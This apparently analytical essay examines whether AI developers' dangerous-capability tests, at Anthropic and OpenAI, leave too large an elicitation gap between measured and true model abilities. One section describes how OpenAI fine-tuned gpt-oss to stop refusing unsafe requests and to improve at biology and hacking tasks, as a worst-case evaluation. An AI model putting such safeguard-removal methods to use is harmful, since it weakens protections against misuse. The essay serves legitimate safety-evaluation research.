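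In May 2024, a commenter asked how high a forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The employee who had helped with the forecasts thought it reasonable to carry on "basically regardless of the probability" because, in his view, the yellow lines gave early warning and were backed by the 6x buffer. He expected Anthropic to repeat its tests early if it found a technique likely to push a model past a yellow line, and he thought the forecasts were mainly useful for showing where more research was needed. He also worried that tying a pause to the forecasts would distort them.

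His last point is a good one, because a forecaster who knows that a high number will stop a colleague's project has a reason to choose a lower one. But it also means that the forecasts didn't directly protect anyone, since Anthropic could predict a 30% chance of an alarm and proceed as if it had predicted 3%.

### How much can a model gain between tests?

In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had left too little time for better ones. It kept the 4x trigger but now measured it on the pretrained model, so improvements made after pretraining no longer counted towards it. The six-month limit was meant to cover those improvements. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for estimating the improvements' effect more precisely.

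It did have an informal guess. Stein-Perlman quotes a footnote in which Anthropic estimated how quickly AI models had improved between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

The third factor covers fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding and similar work. The following arithmetic shows what it implies for the testing schedule, if the gains arrive at a steady rate:

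- Six months of post-training improvement adds √3, or about 1.7x.
- A model just short of both triggers may therefore have gained almost 4 × 1.7, or about 7x, since the last full round of tests.

That is more than the old 6x buffer. With a three-month limit, the same calculation gives about 5.3x, which fits inside the buffer. The old schedule was probably safer still, because Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included fine-tuning improvements, so some of them would have counted towards the 4x.

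Delays would raise the 7x figure. Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and decide within about a month of a trigger, and another month of post-training progress would bring the figure to about 7.6x. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman also objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due. If it checked every two months, it might check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. A model just under the 4x trigger could have gained about 8x by then. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended to wait no more than six months.

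The result is sensitive to the guess of 3x a year for post-training, which Stein-Perlman suspected was too high. At 2.25x a year, the worst case would be exactly 6x, and at any lower rate the old buffer would hold. The worst case also combines two limits that a model won't usually reach together. At Anthropic's average rate of 35x a year, a model would gain about 5.9x in six months. So a schedule of this kind would use up nearly all of the old buffer in an average six months, and a bad six months would exceed it.

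Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the model met neither trigger relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require new evaluations. Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily.

All of these figures describe growth since the last test. Relying on them means assuming that the last test measured the model correctly, which critics dispute. If the testers had missed another 5x, the total would be about 35x, as much as Anthropic estimated for a whole year of progress.

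### How large are elicitation gaps?

A missed improvement of 5x would not have been extraordinary. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as prompting, scaffolding, tool use and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to an increase of more than 5x, and some to more than 20x. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

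These figures are dated, because developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. A tester can't gain much by telling a model to reason step by step if it already does so by default. The gains from combining techniques also don't necessarily multiply, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues collected published results and ran no experiments of their own. But their survey shows that a tester who left out a basic technique in 2023 could easily have missed more than the 1.5x left over in Anthropic's buffer.

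Later results also show gaps of very different sizes, from the noticeable gain METR got from DeepSeek-R1 to the rise from 5% to 100% on one of Meta's hacking tests. We can't tell from either result how much training compute would have had the same effect. A rise from 5% to 100% might correspond to a small difference in effective compute, if the model could almost do the tasks already, or to a huge one.

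One forum commenter argues that the gap from scaffolding, at least, is often modest. He points out that METR gained little from its early work on scaffolding compared with what it could have gained by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. He takes this as some evidence that even the best scaffolds of three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically. He worries more about training, because reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, persuaded him that earlier models had a good deal of unused ability.

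If he is right, the size of the gap depends heavily on who is trying to close it. A small criminal group can download a scaffold but would struggle to repeat the training that turned ordinary models into reasoning models. A well-funded group with a stolen model might manage some of that training. The gap is also hard to define because, as Anthropic's *Reflections* points out, there is no clear boundary between eliciting a capability very thoroughly and training the model to have it, and with no limit on training, almost any model has a large gap.

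A developer can avoid this problem by stating what resources it assumes an attacker has. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques. These were techniques available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also left a margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing, but acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

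The same policy required informal forecasts of how much elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score in the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts good enough to rely on in judgments about risk, which implies that they weren't yet good enough.

### Measuring the distance in the same units

To compare the gap with the margin, a developer has to measure both on the same scale. The estimates above are in effective compute, while most test results are percentages. To convert between them, the developer needs a record of how scores on a given test rise with effective compute.

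The invented developer from earlier has a threshold of 60% on a set of hacking challenges, and its testers get 20%. If it has found that every 4x increase in effective compute adds about 10 points, the model would need four such increases, or 256x more effective compute, to reach the threshold. Even if better elicitation and six months of progress were together equivalent to a 35x increase, the score would rise by only about 26 points, to 46%. A model that starts at 40% would reach about 66% and pass the threshold.

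When the threshold is 256x away, it doesn't matter whether the gap is 5x or 35x. Hubinger may have had something like this in mind, and it would explain why Stein-Perlman accepted the conclusion.

Real scores are less orderly. Stein-Perlman notes that developers can't observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from benchmarks, which gives noisy results. Scores may also stay flat for several model generations and then climb quickly. The gain from elicitation also varies by task. A web browser, for example, helps a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others. A developer that relies on this conversion should therefore show the curve for the specific test it is using.

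Anthropic could not have made the comparison for hacking, because its May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic still claimed to have ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4. The model had solved two of four network challenges, which Anthropic called key indicators of catastrophic risk, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. On another set of simulated networks, Anthropic said only that the new model did generally better than the old one, which had already passed two out of three. Claude Opus 4 might still have been far from dangerous, but Anthropic could not show how far without a threshold.

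The case for a safety margin was stronger for AI research. Anthropic used an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It considered a model that hadn't reached this checkpoint to be below both of its AI research thresholds, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. This margin doesn't depend on converting anything into effective compute. A model that can't complete programming tasks lasting a few hours is unlikely to be able to replace an employee who works on projects lasting months.

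The checkpoint still needs decent elicitation, because a model might fail a four-hour task only for lack of a suitable tool. But the testers have room for error, since they would reach a false verdict only if their elicitation were so weak that the model failed short tasks despite being able to do the whole job. They lost this protection once a model passed the checkpoint, because Anthropic then had to begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

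### From a number to a judgment

The October 2024 revision dropped the 6x buffer, along with the rule about spending 1% of training compute on elicitation. The changes since 2023 look like this:

| Policy | What prompted a new assessment | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A 4x rise in effective compute, or three months | 6x, as an aim |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | A 4x rise, not counting post-training, or six months of post-training work | "Sufficiently far" below, with no number |
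| July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for the release of a significantly more capable model | No number |

In the changelog to its current policy, Anthropic says the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer it should require. It also found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. It replaced the fixed rules with promises to match the effort attackers were likely to make and to give informal estimates of future progress.

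This candid explanation weakens Hubinger's reply, given at the time of the same revision, that the margin was wide enough. Anthropic was saying that it didn't know how wide a margin it needed. Both could be true, since someone who can't calculate a safe margin may still recognise a very large one. But his reply could convince outsiders only while the margin was so large that its exact size didn't matter.

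The distance also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model with a 50% success rate on the two-to-eight-hour tasks. In 2024, it made that ability a checkpoint and added a higher threshold, which a model would reach by either fully automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerating AI progress. By July 2026, the first of these criteria had become the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. A model with unchanged abilities would therefore be further from the threshold in 2026 than in 2023.

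Anthropic made the first of these changes because it had concluded that the abilities described in 2023 didn't call for the stronger safeguards. That may well be right, and a company should be able to correct a threshold it set too low. Stein-Perlman, who agreed that the threshold for AI research was now much higher, also thought that strict commitments made in advance could waste resources. But a developer that cites a wide margin should say how much of it comes from the model's low scores and how much from a change in the threshold.

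### As the thresholds came closer

The margin in Hubinger's reply applied to the models of 2024. By May 2025, about seven months later, Anthropic no longer had a reliable margin for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic recalls in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had judged an earlier model not to need the stronger safeguards, but had warned that models in the near future might. It then released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

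The warning system worked in the sense that Anthropic noticed the approaching threshold and had protections ready. The episode also shows how quickly a wide margin can disappear. A developer that relied on the margin in 2024 instead of improving its elicitation would have needed much better elicitation a few months later, when small differences had begun to matter.

By 2026, some of the tests were too easy to measure a model's full capabilities. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety testing, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the company's concrete tests. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but it had to make judgment calls to reach that conclusion. A model that passes every test might be just above the level of the hardest task or far beyond it, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

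A verdict reached in this way needs evidence from somewhere other than the test, possibly from a close look at how the model fails. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines separate failures that more work could probably fix from those it probably couldn't. If a model fails because it never received the right tool, the gap between what it did and what it could do may be large. If it has every tool and still can't form a sensible plan, more scaffolding is less likely to help. METR warns that its recommendations are informed guesses and that it has not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expects.

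Developers could also measure the gap after the fact. In 2024, Anthropic predicted what three months of better elicitation might do for Claude 3 Opus, and at the time it was retesting its most capable model every three months. Testing an unchanged model on the same tasks before and after the extra elicitation work would have shown how much the first round missed and whether 30% was a sensible forecast. Such a comparison gives only a minimum, since even the second round may miss something, but a few of them would give a developer some basis for estimating its usual gap.

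Experience with a released model can also provide evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that there is very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but finds the company's own evidence inadequate. METR bases its agreement partly on its own evaluations and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. After a release, many people try to get as much as they can from a model, and together they do far more elicitation than a company's testers could.

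This kind of evidence works better for automated research than for weapons development, because someone who had automated a field of research would probably want the world to know, while someone using a model to develop a weapon would keep quiet. The evidence also arrives too late to justify the release. When Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4.6, it had to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

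## Do limits of time and money excuse thinner elicitation?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its testers far less time before a release than it used to. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com.

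Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites one person who said testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. At the time of the report, OpenAI was preparing to release o3, possibly within a week. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said a person involved in testing o3, who blamed the rush on demand for the model.

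Other reports repeated the story the same day, including Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. They all relied on the *Financial Times*, so they don't independently confirm it. But OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become quicker. Windows Central reports that the company attributed the shorter schedule to automation, so the disagreement was about whether testing had become worse.

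### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made testing more efficient by automating some tests, and that it had still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (quoted in Outsource Accelerator, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*).

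OpenAI explained its approach more fully on 15 April, four days after the story appeared, when it published a new version of its safety policy. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. The policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguishes these "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, work by outside evaluators, and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. Neither document mentions the newspaper's report.

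Automation is a good answer for dangers that testers already understand. Once they discover that a model can troubleshoot a certain laboratory procedure, they can write a test for that ability and run it on every later model within hours. But discovering the ability may take much longer. If testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, a week of running existing tests might well have missed them.

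Under the new policy, OpenAI can also rule out a dangerous capability using automated tests alone, without a deep dive. It sets a score for each test in advance that would suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Skipping the deep dive is reasonable if earlier ones have shown that the automated tests give accurate results for similar models. To support its claim of efficiency, OpenAI could publish the scores from both kinds of testing on the same model, along with the time each took.

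The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model from before training ended. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

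Testing a checkpoint does give testers more time, because they can start before the model is finished. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the testing organisation METR recommends more emphasis on earlier testing and on forecasting what models will be able to do, instead of more testing just before release. It argues that a powerful model can already be a danger while the company develops it and uses it internally. So the former employee's objection is strongest when a company tests only a checkpoint. A developer could run its slow, expensive tests on the checkpoint and then repeat the automated ones on the final model. If the scores barely changed, that would be some evidence that the two versions really were nearly identical.

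### The promise to fine-tune

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the most specific criticism. He argued that the company might be underestimating the worst risks because it had not fine-tuned its most advanced models to see how capable someone could make them at dangerous tasks, such as engineering a more transmissible virus.

OpenAI had promised this kind of test in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It committed to evaluating "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. A misuse vector is a way someone could use the model to cause harm. OpenAI wanted to know the "worst known case" in each dangerous field, and planned to repeat the tests as often as needed, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. The schedule was demanding as well as the method, since Anthropic's trigger at the time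 was a fourfold increase.

Adler praised the promise. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he writes that OpenAI was the only company to commit to testing such task-specific versions, but that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. He also left this open in his comments to the press, saying that if OpenAI was not keeping the commitment, "the public deserves to know". The Decoder's summary is more definite, saying that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

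OpenAI's answer on this point is available only as a paraphrase in The Decoder, which writes that there is no standardised requirement for processes like fine-tuning, and that OpenAI says it follows best practices and documents them transparently. It is unclear whether the remark about standards came from OpenAI or from the outlet. Either way, it doesn't answer Adler, who was holding OpenAI to its own policy. The lack of an industry standard might explain why two companies fine-tune in different ways, but not why a company would leave out a step it had promised to take.

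OpenAI removed the general promise in the new policy. It now said that its elicitation should match the access it expects attackers to have, and gave fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.) In its list of changes, OpenAI described the new passage as more detail on its approach to elicitation, and didn't mention that fine-tuning had become conditional.

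A serious argument supports the change. If people can use a model only through OpenAI's website or programming interface, and OpenAI doesn't let them fine-tune it, then no attacker would have a fine-tuned version. Testing one would cost money and might make the model look more dangerous than it is.

However, someone might steal the weights, and OpenAI requires its stronger security controls only when a model reaches its High threshold. If the company leaves out fine-tuning because it assumes the weights are safe, then uses the lower score to decide how well to protect them, its reasoning is partly circular. Fine-tuning also gives testers a quick way to look for abilities that users might later reach through better prompts and scaffolding. If a model still did badly after fine-tuning, testers would have a much stronger case for ruling out a dangerous capability.

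A commenter under Adler's post, whom another participant calls Daniel, is apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI. He recalls telling colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning did not eventually become an important part of them. He writes that they agreed and planned to use weaker techniques for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised that fine-tuning was still not the norm.

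Someone else in the thread points out that companies sometimes already have a version of a model that specialises in some field, and don't seem to test that version either. This weakens the appeal to cost, because the developer has already paid for the training and only has to pay for the test.

### Anthropic's longer cycle

Anthropic moved from a three-month to a six-month cycle because it wanted to test better. It wrote in its announcement, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, that the three-month cycle had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies".

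This is plausible. If a round of tests takes a month, a team that tests every three months spends four months of the year running them, while a team that tests every six months spends two. That leaves the second team two more months to improve its prompts, tools and tasks. The old rule was also awkward to follow. One commenter understood it to require finishing each round within three months of the last, even though nobody knew in advance how long a thorough round would take. Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, which is a trivial delay but consistent with a team that had little time to spare.

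A longer cycle leaves more improvement untested. On the worst-case figures given earlier, a model could gain about 7x in effective compute between rounds instead of about 5.3x, so the extra three months add a factor of about 1.3. But if the time saved lets testers find an ability that their old methods understated by more than that factor, the longer cycle gives a more accurate picture of the model. This is quite possible, since common techniques such as better prompting have had the same effect as 5x or more compute, but it depends on Anthropic having spent the time on better methods.

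Stein-Perlman accepted that six months was fine at the time. He expected to be less comfortable once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, because a company might then rely on a test from several months earlier instead of testing the final model before release. But he also recognized that testing just before release delays the launch, which gives the company a reason to rush.

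OpenAI's testers described this sort of pressure in April 2025. When tests follow a fixed calendar, no product launch has to wait for the results, so the testers can take their time. But the company may release a model they have never tested. A developer near a threshold probably needs both a slow, scheduled round of testing and a quick round on the final model.

### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

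OpenAI did carry out malicious fine-tuning later in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, notes that determined attackers may fine-tune such models to get past refusals or make them better at causing harm.

OpenAI did not ask outside evaluators to repeat the work. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), it explained that the experiments were resource-intensive and needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". It asked outsiders to review its methods instead. Over several weeks, it showed them records of the model's test runs and details of the training, and collected their recommendations, some of which changed the final process. OpenAI was describing its own practice, not answering a particular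 critic.

A method review is much cheaper than a second experiment, and it can catch serious mistakes. Reviewers may notice that the training data leaves out an important kind of task, or that a test scores correct answers as failures. But they can't find out what results a different team would have got from the model. If OpenAI's trainers missed a useful technique, reviewers won't catch the omission unless they think of the technique themselves.

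Developers can also reduce some of the cost to outsiders. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and sometimes covers their model usage costs. It also lets them use versions without refusals when it judges this necessary. It could in principle let a few outside specialists plan a fine-tuning run and carry it out on OpenAI's computers. That would raise security and confidentiality problems, but the evaluators wouldn't need their own large computing cluster.

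OpenAI's explanation implies that if only a major AI company can do this kind of fine-tuning, most attackers can't, so the tests looked at a threat that hardly any of them pose. If many attackers can do it, capable outside evaluators should be able to as well. Many attackers could pose the threat while only a major AI company could test for it, but only if finding the worst case is much harder than carrying out one attack. That may be true, because a tester who wants to know the most that anyone could get out of a model has to try many methods across several kinds of harm, while an attacker needs only one method that works for one purpose.

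### What an attacker can spend

In the November post, OpenAI gives no figure for the cost of its fine-tuning, but figures from other work allow a rough comparison between testers and attackers.

An attacker can easily spend more time than the testers. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic assumed that the people covered by its weapons threshold would have funding and up to a year to invest. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, while ten testers working 40 hours each for one week put in 400. The testers know far more and have better tools, so they get more done per hour. But they have to cover every danger the company worries about, and the attacker can use whatever techniques other people publish during the year.

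Running the model is cheap for both testers and attackers. METR allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to 8 million tokens on a task. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt would cost at most $80. A tester who gave a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would spend up to $80,000, while an attacker who cared about only one task could make ten attempts at it for up to $800. A company that can afford to train a leading model can't plausibly say it couldn't afford the $80,000.

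Further training costs more. The techniques surveyed by Davidson and colleagues typically cost at most 1% of the original training cost. For a large model, most individuals couldn't afford that much, but a government or a rich criminal group could. They would also need the weights, suitable data and people with the skills to do the work. The survey covers only published techniques, so its figure isn't the cost of the most thorough fine-tuning possible.

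These comparisons suggest that a developer can rarely argue that attackers face the same limits on prompting, tools and repeated attempts. The argument is stronger for large-scale training, provided the weights stay secret. For a model like gpt-oss, whose weights remain available, it weakens over time as computing power gets cheaper and more people learn to fine-tune.

### What cost can show about a model

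Developers can cite limited time or money to explain why their elicitation was weak. If testers had only a week, that may fully explain why they tried three prompts and no fine-tuning, but it isn't a reason to think the model is safe.

A developer may also claim that the information from stronger tests wasn't worth the expense, and this can be correct. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm. Suppose another month of testing had a 1% chance of showing that a model was over the threshold, and acting on that discovery would reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point. The month of testing would then prevent about $20 million in expected damage (0.01 × 0.01 × $200 billion). If the chance of discovery were only one in 10,000, it would prevent about $200,000, and the company might reasonably skip it.

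These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate them. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would lose sales and fall behind competitors if it delayed, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Five days after the newspaper's story, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models, arguing that safety shouldn't put a company behind. If every company had to wait, each would lose less ground to competitors, and lack of time would be a much weaker excuse.

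Even when skipping a test is the right decision, the developer knows less as a result. It can honestly say that the model is *probably* below the threshold and that finding out more would have taken too much time or money, but it shouldn't say that it has ruled the danger out. OpenAI partly concedes this in its policy, which treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, whereas ruling out a danger requires a ceiling. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but the policy gives no number or rule for doing so.

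A developer can cite the cost of stronger elicitation as support for ruling out a dangerous capability only if that cost would also limit an attacker. The developer would have to describe that attacker, explain why the attacker couldn't get the same improvement more cheaply, for example by using someone else's scaffolding, and say how long this would remain true. The argument might hold at release but fail a year later, after someone had published a better method or stolen the weights.

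When OpenAI tests safeguards, its policy suggests recording "success per resources", meaning the resources testers needed to break through. A developer could report elicitation in the same way, giving the model's score after ten hours of work, after 100, and after fine-tuning at a stated price. If the score levelled off well before the budget of a likely attacker, the developer would have a decent argument that more effort would add little. If it was still rising when the budget ran out, readers would know that the last score understated what the model can do.

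### Spending more near the threshold

Developers can't give every model the most expensive tests and don't need to. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, allows low-cost tests for models substantially less capable than the leading models or than any hazardous ones. To qualify, a model must have weaker general abilities than the leading systems of an earlier date (the template suggests early 2024) and score substantially below both those systems and human experts on low-cost tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers begin more thorough tests when a model no longer meets these conditions.

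This approach has the advantage of relying on more than a single cheap test. If stronger models have been in use for a year without enabling a disaster, a weaker one is less likely to enable one, even if its own tests were poor. Frontier companies can't use this evidence for their newest models, because nobody has used anything stronger.

OpenAI follows a similar principle in combining scalable evaluations with deep dives. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch's newsletter, describes the scalable evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. The framework leaves the Safety Advisory Group to decide when a deep dive is necessary, including when automated scores suggest that a model may be near Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold.

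The weakness is that the developer uses a cheap test to decide whether a model gets an expensive one. If poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, the model will never get the test that would reveal the danger. The developer therefore has to set the trigger for the expensive test low enough to allow for errors in the cheap one. The invented developer's danger line is 60% on a set of hacking challenges. If its past deep dives have raised scores by as much as 25 points, it should set the trigger at 35% or lower, since a model that scores 36% on the cheap test might really be capable of 61%.

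It would also need to test some low-scoring models in depth occasionally. Otherwise it would measure the gap only for models that already looked dangerous, and the 25 points might be far too small for the rest.

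## What happened when OpenAI answered elicitation criticisms one by one?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it invited outsiders to criticise its malicious fine-tuning. It then published a summary of the recommendations it had accepted and explained why it had rejected some of the others. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account of how OpenAI had responded. Readers can compare the two, although METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

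OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss or add safeguards now that the model weights are public. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more safety tests were needed before the release, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to find out whether an attacker could push it to High in biology or cybersecurity with further training.

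### How OpenAI trained the model to be dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker (a person or group) with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on it.

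This is a generous budget. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Even $1 million would be almost a quarter of that, far more than the 1% or less typical in Davidson and colleagues' survey. However, Wallace and colleagues don't say how much OpenAI itself spent.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Here, OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its general abilities.

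For the biology version, OpenAI continued the training on public and internal sets of biology and chemistry questions. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to identify them. OpenAI also trained the model to search the web while solving problems, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on such tests.

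OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a terminal with common security tools and a web browser. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

OpenAI also tried several ways of using repeated attempts. On a multiple-choice biology test, it had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. On the hacking challenges, it had the model propose several next steps and choose the best, and it measured how pass@k rose with the number of attempts. It also trained a version of the model on successful solutions from another OpenAI model.

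OpenAI didn't fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to High capability in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to change this substantially.

### Results against the untuned model and o3

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests. The human baselines vary from test to test, which becomes important later.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Compared with people |
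|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Above an approximate expert baseline of 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published protocols) | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished protocols) | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
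| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | No measured baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No measured baseline |

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. The original model scored 0% on the questions requiring long written answers because it refused them, while the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. Neither helped with hacking, since the original model never refused those tests and the fine-tuned model used its browser in only about a quarter of its attempts. The fine-tuned model's score on the professional hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error.

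Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts did not raise the biology score, and none of the extra methods for hacking added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional challenges at least once would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for weaknesses, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

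They also report that the hacking version failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. Some of these problems look like the spurious failures that Goemans and colleagues want testers to remove. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small, and that the results could improve with more elaborate scaffolding or by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. So the study gives a much better lower bound than an ordinary test, but it doesn't establish the worst case.

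OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The comparison with o3 supports this only if o3 was below High, which Stein-Perlman had questioned two months earlier. By July, OpenAI was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold can't have been far away.

OpenAI's second argument for the release was that, on most of the biology tests, an open model from another company already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competitors, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This is decent evidence that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger. But it doesn't show that the model was below High, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps by different companies could still reach a dangerous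 level.

### What the reviewers could criticise

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR; Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI hacking agents; and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. It gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and the results of fine-tuning an older model, o4-mini. They could also question the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of their recommendations, so the reviewers could influence the tests as well as the write-up.

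The review was narrow. METR explains that a recommendation had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the model. It also excluded some ways the model might become more dangerous, such as a biology company extensively retraining it and publishing the result for others to build on.

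METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If o3's ProtocolQA score was too low, OpenAI's main evidence that o3 and gpt-oss were below High would be much weaker.

METR asked OpenAI to check that test for errors and to train the model on more tasks like it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so it fixed the test and ran all the models again. It also gave the models more opportunity to show what they could do by adding the protocols with o3's errors to the training data and creating TroubleshootingBench, which is built from protocols that experts had used themselves and that aren't available online.

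Three more urgent recommendations asked OpenAI to define the attacker's resources, show how scores changed with more computing power at test time, and separate refusals from real failures. METR judged that OpenAI had followed all three, but credited it with showing the effect of extra computing power on only one test. The remaining recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High.

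### Eight or nine recommendations?

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of its 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table comes to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | All carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

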